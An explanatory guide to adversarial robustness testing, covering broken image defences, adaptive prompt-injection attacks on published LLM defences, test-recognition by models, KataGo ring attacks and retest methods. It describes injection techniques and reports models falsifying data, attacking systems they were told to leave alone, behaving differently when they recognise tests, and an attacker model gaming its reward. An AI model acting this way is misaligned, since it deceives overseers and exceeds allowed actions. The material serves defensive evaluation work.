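The easiest way to stop a gradient attack is to make the gradient useless, but this doesn't remove the errors the attack would have found. For example, the linear classifier from earlier answers "dog" when its score is positive. If the score is rounded to six decimal places, it changes only in tiny jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged. Measured robust accuracy then equals clean accuracy. But rounding changes the score by at most half a millionth, so changing each colour value by just over 4 levels still turns a dog with a score of 0.5 into a cat. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient. An attacker who doesn't know can still estimate the gradient by raising one colour value at a time by one level, which changes the score by about 39 millionths.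 This example adapts one in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

Real defences did much the same, often by accident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Some included a step like rounding. Others added randomness, so that each gradient pointed in a different direction, or ran the image through such a long calculation that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large. They replaced the awkward steps with smooth approximations when calculating the gradient, and averaged over the randomness. This broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

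| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

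In the first case, the original results already suggested that the full-access attack was weak. A model using thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of on-off values, was 80% accurate against an attacker with full access but only 67% accurate against images made to fool a different model. This is the hardness inversion described earlier. The adapted attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

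Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among five signs of a hidden gradient. The other four are that a one-step attack beats a many-step one, random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses, allowing larger changes to the input doesn't raise the attack's success rate, and even unlimited changes don't fool the model every time. Many researchers then took the absence of these signs as proof that a test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this isn't proof, because some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs.

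Adversarial training was the main defense that held up. Athalye and colleagues could fool adversarially trained models some of the time but couldn't push their accuracy below what the developers had claimed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the method still holds up in tests, although it scales poorly to large models.

### An adaptive attack can be weak too

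An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. If the developer then changes the defence, the old attack is no longer adaptive, and the tester has to design a new one.

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing image defences included an attack they called adaptive, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken another defence, instead of working out what would break their own.

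The original tests of the K-Winners-Take-All defense lacked an attack designed for how it works. In each layer of the network, the defense keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a very poor guide to the surrounding area. The developers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and also tried images that fooled a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps and saw the loss jump around instead of rising steadily. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

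No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, so running a standard suite of attacks can't replace studying each defence. *Auto-ART* describes a later example, in which defences used an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Their robustness collapsed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness.

### Twelve defences for language models

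Developers of language-model defences then repeated the mistake. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most had tested their defences against a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a generic search that used little compute. The team attacked twelve published defences, some meant to stop users from getting harmful answers and others to stop prompt injection. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four filter text with a separate detector, and two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

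The team used four kinds of search for attacks. The first followed gradients. In the second, a language model wrote attacks and was trained on their scores by reinforcement learning. In the third, an evolutionary search, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers didn't test any defence with all four, because they picked the methods they expected to work best on each. They used the gradient search on only one defence.

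The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Two of the prompt-based defences were Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate the user's instructions from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. Success rates against these two were as low as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks but above 95% under the evolutionary search.

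Knowing how the defence worked helped less than one might expect. The defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls from the two runs. On one model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of it and 95% of the time with a full description.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. This is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness, but it doesn't show whether a defence makes attacks too expensive for the attackers a company expects to face.

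The study's figures are mixed on how much harder a defence makes an attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evolutionary search needed a median of 13 attempts without a defence and 20 with MELON, counting only the cases where it succeeded. MELON seems to have hindered human attackers much more. In the one scenario tested with MELON, the share of their submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. The automated search could also see each detector's confidence score, which an outside attacker might not be able to do.

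### Try the attack on an undefended copy

The study's most useful control is the undefended model. The table gives some of the results on AgentDojo, where PIGuard is one of the four detectors.

| Model and defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Evolutionary search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 74.2% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% |
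| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 72.2% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 76.3% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 53.6% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested a new defence with this attack on this model would have measured a 0% attack success rate whether or not the defence worked.

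Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini. In the table, spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini it was associated with a fall from 75% to 47%. With 80 test cases, a 28-point drop is hard to attribute to the choice of cases. It could still reflect an unlucky search, because Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too.

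If a model's resistance comes from its training, the tester can't simply switch it off. An older model that is known to fail can serve as the control instead.

### Give the attacker more attempts

If more effort produces more successful attacks, the search is at least working. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared one attempt from a fixed list with up to ten attempts by an attacker model that revised its prompts. The tests used 300 harmful requests and two small open models. One defence, the self-reminder, restates the model's safety duties. The layered defence combines the self-reminder with Spotlighting and has the model review its own answer before release.

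| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, Spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good in the fixed test, but with ten attempts Spotlighting failed almost twice as often. Against ten attempts, the layered defence still prevented about three-quarters of the successful attacks on Llama but only about two-fifths on Qwen, perhaps because Qwen was worse at recognising harm in its own answers. The layered defence also made Llama refuse 25.6% of a set of harmless requests worded to look harmful, up from 8.0%.

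Most of the increase came from trying again. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, the fixed test succeeded on 11. An attacker that couldn't see the model's replies succeeded on 41, and one that could see them succeeded on 48. Neither attacker was told which defence it faced, and both used a small model, so a well-informed attacker would probably do better. Time and hardware are poor reasons to skip such a test, since ten attempts at one request took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card.

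If every attack fails no matter how many attempts the attacker gets, the tester should loosen the other limits on the attacker until the system fails. For the security assistant, that could mean moving the planted text from a web page into the company's own policy documents. If that has no effect, the tester should check the logs to see whether the text ever reached the model.

### Read the attempts marked as unsuccessful

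Automatic judges often raise false alarms, but they can also miss real failures and so produce a clean result. A program that checks only the ticket's severity would miss a run in which the assistant kept the rating at "high" but left the signs of intrusion out of its summary. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the automatic check was sometimes wrong, so human judges settled appeals. The researchers also checked all their successful attacks by hand. The reinforcement-learning attacker had learned to earn high scores against one defence by repeating a string many times, so those scores were not evidence of how well the defence worked.

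Some attempts can't succeed whatever the model does. Nasr and colleagues excluded cases where one detector had deleted the secret the attacker wanted, after misclassifying it as an attack. Crashed runs, expired passwords and exhausted query limits also make success impossible. The tester should therefore read a random sample of the unsuccessful attempts and confirm that the attack reached the model, the goal was achievable and the model resisted.

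### Defences that held up better

The twelve defences exclude the strongest kind available for agents, which fixes the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out these designs, such as AgentDojo's tool filter, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. A test that finds no failures is much more convincing when the defence's design explains why the attacks failed. These designs protect only tasks that the agent can plan in advance, so a fair test should concentrate on tasks where later steps depend on what the agent reads.

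Training against automated attackers has also improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections from an automated attacker, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate per attempt fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. However, OpenAI had trained the model with the same general approach to automated attack.

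Its test of long conversations is better evidence of general resistance, because the attackers adapted to the model's replies and were quite different from those used in training. The model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attackers were allowed, and it did better than earlier models. In a separate Gray Swan test, the estimated chance of at least one successful injection within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Those attacks came from competitions held months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra.

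### When the model recognises the test

Even a strong, well-aimed attack can give a misleading result if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. It might behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it assumes nothing in a simulation matters.

A language model's training data includes text about AI tests, and its output can depend on clues that a scenario is artificial. A simple image classifier doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same pixels the same label in the laboratory and on the road. Somebody could plant a backdoor that responds to a mark found only in test images, but without one the classifier wouldn't distinguish a test from real use.

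Researchers have three ways to measure whether a model recognizes a test. The first is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked where each came from. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

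These scores depend partly on which transcripts are used. Every model tested rated conversations written by one Claude model as the most realistic, so a model might be telling writing styles apart rather than recognizing tests. Li and colleagues correct for part of this effect. They treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, but this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

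The second way is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. This is a lower bound on how often the model recognised a test, because it can do so without writing it down. The third way is to look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a signal that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

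### How far recognition weakens a clean result

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This kind of intervention is the best check available, but it requires access to the model's internals.

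Without it, a tester can calculate a cautious upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share $w$ of $n$ runs as tests. Only the other $n(1-w)$ runs then give information about its behaviour in real use. If $w$ is 50.6%, 3,000 clean runs count as about 1,480, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If $w$ is 95%, they count as 150, and the limit is 2%. Even these limits may be too low, because a model does not always say when it recognises a test, and it may recognise the most serious scenarios most easily.

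In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra often mentioned being tested and Apollo had little time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

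More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The fall was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned a test, so those tasks don't explain the improvement. Astra could still have misbehaved less because it recognised tests without mentioning them, especially as OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning.

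Astra also had no failures in one test but failed in a later one. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking challenges with a tempting shortcut through a system they weren't supposed to attack. Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. AISI then gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation that appeared to have open internet access, modelled on real incidents like the one in July 2026. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

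AISI's result is also harder to interpret because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when that suspicion is correct, the 60 failures are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly stating that they were simulated, so a tester shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the model said it was in a test.

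## Repair the system, test it again and report the result

Once a tester has confirmed a failure, the system's owner has to decide what to change. Suppose planted text on a web page got the security assistant to downgrade a serious incident. Blocking that page would stop the reported attack but leave the assistant just as easy to fool with another page. A repair has to address the whole class of failure, and every option has some drawback in ordinary use.

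### What each repair costs

| Repair | For the security assistant | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Train it on alerts with planted text until it rates them correctly | It may get worse at ordinary alerts |
| Filter its inputs | Discard any page that a detector flags | It loses the genuine evidence on flagged pages |
| Limit its permissions | Require an analyst's approval to close an incident | Analysts spend time on approvals |
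| Narrow the conditions of use | Use it only for alerts that need no outside web pages | People handle the other alerts |
| Withdraw it | Go back to sorting alerts by hand | The company loses the whole benefit |

Limiting the assistant's permissions can add a lot of work. If the assistant used to close 10,000 minor alerts a month and an analyst needs two minutes to approve each closure, the limit adds about 333 hours a month. Narrowing the conditions of use takes less work when operators can easily tell which cases to exclude, as with a vehicle detector that fails in thick fog. Withdrawing the system makes sense when the failure is serious, an attacker can repeat it at will and no repair has passed a retest.

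A hand-written rule can be enough to fix a mistake that somebody can state precisely. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the researchers who first attacked KataGo could patch by hand its tendency to pass too early, but not its misjudgement of ring-shaped groups. A short rule can forbid a pass, but nobody has one for recognising when a ring of stones is about to die.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of several repairs for an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, then 420 attacked cases with each of five fixed kinds of planted text.

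| Repair | Attack success rate | Task success without attack | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 61.86% | 44.48% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.29% | 63.92% | 25.52% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.33% | 63.92% | 33.76% |
| CaMeL (restricts what untrusted text can affect) | 1.71% | 57.73% | 37.05% |
| PIPETTE (retraining) | 0.48% | 64.95% | 57.86% |

The filters seem to have no downside until somebody attacks. Then they discard the whole flagged tool result, including the data the agent needs for the user's task. CaMeL has one model plan the work from the user's request alone, while a second model without access to tools reads the untrusted text. Because the first model sees only the request, CaMeL struggles with tasks that an agent can't plan in advance.

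The differences in the third column are small, since 64.95% is 63 of the 97 tasks and 61.86% is 60. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten PIGuard with attacks adapted to it.

Retraining can also do far more damage than the table suggests. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate recorded correct runs in the presence of planted text, its success on ordinary tasks fell from 40.21% to 15.46% with one set of attacks and 16.49% with another. They argue that such training can teach an agent to give up whenever the data contains anything phrased as a command.

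In a NIST presentation, Vassilev argued that nobody can maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, so organisations have to choose their priorities. It is sensible to expect this trade-off by default, but the PIPETTE result suggests that a repair doesn't always have to lower ordinary performance.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small even after an attacker has changed each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over attacks:

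$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The attacker chooses a change that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses parameters that minimize the resulting loss (the outer minimum). In practice, the developer takes a batch of images, attacks each one with projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. The next batch needs new attacks because the model has changed and the earlier attacks may no longer be the worst.

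The linear classifier from earlier relies on all 3,072 colour values, and the worst permitted change turns a dog with a score of 0.5 into a "cat". Suppose another classifier uses only 500 of those values, with weights of the same size, and gives the dog a score of 0.3. The worst change lowers this score by 0.16, so the answer is still "dog". The first classifier looks better on clean images because it is more confident. Adversarial training favours the second one, which ignores 2,572 values that might have helped with other photographs. This is one way that robustness can reduce accuracy.

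Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. Later attacks lowered that only to 44.04%, an unusually small drop for a retested repair. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than networks that only classify clean images well. But the formula covers only changes in $S$, and the developer can only approximate the inner maximum. A model trained against weak attacks may not resist stronger ones.

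The approximation is cruder for agents. Developers often collect a set $A$ of attacks that worked and train on those:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}L(\theta,a)$$

This is an average over known attacks and no longer includes a maximum. Suppose every attack in $A$ starts with a loss of 1, and 95% of them use the same technique. A model that learns to resist only that technique reduces its average loss to 0.05 but remains vulnerable to all other attacks.

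### Three defences for KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether such methods could protect KataGo from the ring attack. This should have been a favourable case, because people can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

KataGo's developer made the first defence. From December 2022, the developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions with rings in them. The December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary.

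For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the current adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from small neighbourhoods as a convolutional network does. If local processing caused KataGo to misjudge large rings, the transformer should have avoided the error. When the transformer searched 512 positions per move, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary.

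All three defences therefore did well against the old attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each one. The table gives the new adversaries' win rates. The figure for the December 2023 version at 65,536 positions comes from the project's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defended system | New adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
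| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
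| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from taking a stone back, and a group of the adversary's stones that looked dead survives. KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training in February 2024, but the May version still lost more than half its games to another ring attack.

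The nine rounds show how misleading a narrow retest can be. With 256 positions searched per move, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. A developer who retested only with that adversary would have approved each version, even though another round of attack training was still to come. All the adversaries in these rounds attacked rings, which differed in size, position and contents. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo's training didn't carry over smoothly from one ring to the next.

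The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 4% of games at 4,096 positions, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired KataGo at that setting. Even so, attacking took much less computing power than defending. The separately trained adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, and the more successful ninth-round adversary took 26%.

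Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, having concluded that convolutional networks don't. They propose ways to find many different attacks with less computing, since the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as the repairs. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

### Later results in games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In positions from 24 games by the original adversary, this reduced the paper's measure of the attack's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The network resists the old attack better, but recorded games can't show what weaknesses a new adversary would find.

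KataGo's official training run moved to transformer networks in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. The 2024 result is a reason not to assume that the change also removed the ring weakness. Finding out would require training an adversary against the new networks.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents for a two-player fighting game. Those trained against changing groups of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. But a newly trained opponent eventually beat every one of them more than half the time, and people could beat them fairly consistently by blocking and kicking low at the right moment.

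### When more findings give a worse repair

The PIPETTE study by He and colleagues examined whether a tool that finds more attacks also produces a better repair. The researchers ran two existing tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against undefended agents on 560 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. Each tool trains a language model to write prompt injections. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the combinations and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

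They then retrained the agents on each collection in two ways, by imitation of correct runs and by reinforcement learning that rewarded completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Finally, they attacked the repaired agents on 40 cases from AgentDojo, using three methods that the training hadn't included. The table gives the highest attack success rate among the three methods, and it includes agents trained on attacks from PIPETTE's own tool.

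| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collections produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups, but only the difference in the first setup is large. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, converts that difference to 19 hijacked tasks against 11 and calls the test small. Even here, a simple 95% interval for the difference, based on the totals, runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points. In the other three setups, the agents differ by one or two tasks. The results are weak evidence that a bigger collection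 makes a repair worse, but they do show that a bigger collection can't be relied on to make it better.

According to He and colleagues, this happens because the tools keep rewording a few techniques. Once a tool finds, for example, that an agent will obey planted text claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing that trick than by looking for another. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

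To test the explanation, they had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a catalogue of up to 32 techniques. Another model then rated how fully the catalogue explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, and they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or fell from early on. PIPETTE's tool later reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

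PIPETTE's tool gets an extra reward for novelty:

$$r=\text{success}\times(1-E)$$

Success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and $E$ is how fully the existing catalogue explains the attack. A working injection with an $E$ of 0.9 gets only 0.1 extra, while one with an $E$ of 0.25 gets 0.75. A failed injection gets nothing extra, so the tool isn't rewarded for text that is strange but doesn't work. The researchers rebuild the catalogue every 25 training steps and keep the old techniques in it, which stops the tool from returning to them later.

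This tool found the most injections of the three tools, 8,299 on Qwen, and its collections gave the most robust agent in all four setups. So a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The evidence for the explanation is still indirect. Nobody has checked the rating model against human judges, and the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks. He and colleagues don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause.

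In the full PIPETTE method, retraining also teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. An attacker with about 250 attempts per case hijacked three models in 17.5%, 70% and 92.5% of the 40 cases before the repair, and in 2.5%, 5% and 10% after it.

That is a large improvement, but the retest was fairly mild. The attacker was a model with 4 billion parameters, and its instructions didn't mention the defence. The researchers also attacked and repaired each agent only once, and they acknowledge that one round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the repaired version.

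### Count techniques as well as attacks

Human attackers also reuse techniques. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from a competition, many of which used the same one in different applications. For example, a fake approval from a vice-president to an expenses agent worked on the same principle as text that made a supply agent inflate an order fifty-fold.

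A tester can report the variety of a collection with entropy, the kind of measure that *PI-Hunter* (2026) uses to score tools that look for injections. If a share $p_j$ of the attacks uses technique $j$, the effective number of techniques is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big)$$

In a collection of 1,000 attacks, 970 might use one technique and 10 might use each of three others. The effective number of techniques is then about 1.2. A collection of 100 attacks spread evenly over four techniques has an effective number of 4, and may well be more useful for a repair. The effective number depends on how finely the tester divides the techniques, so the report has to include the categories.

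### Retesting the class of failure

The first step is to define the class before anyone starts on the repair. "The assistant obeys this sentence" is too narrow, and "prompt injection" is too broad for one retest to settle. For the security assistant, a useful definition would be "text on a retrieved web page lowers the severity rating of a serious incident". It covers planted facts as well as planted commands. The retest can then proceed in four stages:

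1. Rerun the original attack many times. If it still works, the repair has failed. If it doesn't, the developer may have fixed only that example.
2. Try techniques that the developer didn't use in the repair. The tester should withhold whole techniques, because a random sample would mostly contain rewordings of attacks that the developer did use.
3. Have someone who knows how the repair works search for new attacks, with at least the budget that found the first failure. Run the same search on the unrepaired system, to check that it can find anything.
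4. Repeat the ordinary tasks, both with and without an attack, and compare each result with the one from before the repair.

The Go defences passed the first stage and failed the third. Even if no attack succeeds in the third stage, the result only puts an upper limit on the attack success rate. Suppose 6 of 10 separate attack campaigns succeeded before the repair and none of 10 succeed afterwards. The 95% upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is still 26%. A tester who says the class of failure is gone can therefore mean only that a specified search no longer finds it.

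The repair also needs testing. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight rounds of attack and repair on a simulated driving system. In the fifth and sixth rounds, the attacks shifted to the new defence. This was a single run, but the same could easily happen to the security assistant. If a filter discards every page that contains an obvious injection, an intruder can plant one in a page that incriminates them so that the filter discards it. The intruder then still gets the lower rating, even though the assistant never obeys the planted text.

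The variations used in a retest should depend on the type of failure. After removing poisoned data and retraining, a developer should test the model with both the trigger and near-copies of it, and repeat the test after any later training. For a tool fault, the tester should vary which tool breaks, how long it stays broken and how the error message reaches the agent.

### What the report must contain

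Another tester should be able to repeat the work from the report, or at least see why they would get a different result. The paper by He and colleagues is a good example of part of this. Its appendix lists all 40 cases and gives the benchmark's version, the attacking and judging models, the number of attempts and the stopping rule. It also explains that the team chose cases in which simple attacks had already worked on the unrepaired Qwen3-4B. Without that detail, a reader might mistake 47.5% for the failure rate across all tasks.

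A complete report covers the following:

- **The system:** the exact versions of the model, its instructions, tools, permissions, filters and settings, and the dates of the test.
- **The failure:** the objective, the event that counted as failure, who or what judged it, and how often that judge was wrong.
- **The attacker:** their goal, knowledge, access and budget, and whether they knew about the defence.
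- **The cases:** where they came from, how the tester chose them, and whether anyone had seen results first.
- **The procedure:** the attack methods, the number of attempts and restarts, the random seeds and the stopping rule.
- **The controls:** results without an attack, and results for an undefended or unrepaired system.
- **The results:** the outcome of every case, with counts and intervals, the techniques used, and any crashed or excluded runs.
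- **The repair:** what changed, which attacks the developer used, which the tester withheld, and the effect on ordinary tasks.
- **The limits:** which channels and attacks nobody tested, what the test environment blocked, and which risks remain.

The report should also state when the result no longer holds. A new model version, an extra tool or wider permissions can undo a repair, so any of these should lead to another test.

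Publishing the complete attack text makes a test easier to repeat but can help criminals. A public report can describe the techniques and give the counts, while the tester shares the full text only with the developer and other testers who agree to protect it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Annex* similarly distinguishes a report of the test results from a final report. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes calculating the remaining risk and retesting after repairs among the basic steps in its *AI security testing*.

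### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These requirements took effect on 2 August 2025, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

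The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter sets out in more detail than Article 55 how signatories should evaluate models and report to the EU's AI Office. A provider must comply with Article 55 but can show compliance by following the code or in another way.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article sets no maximum attack success rate. The Act separately requires providers to keep test logs and signed, dated test reports in their technical documentation.

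Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay was partly meant to give companies the supporting technical standards before the duties begin, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains.

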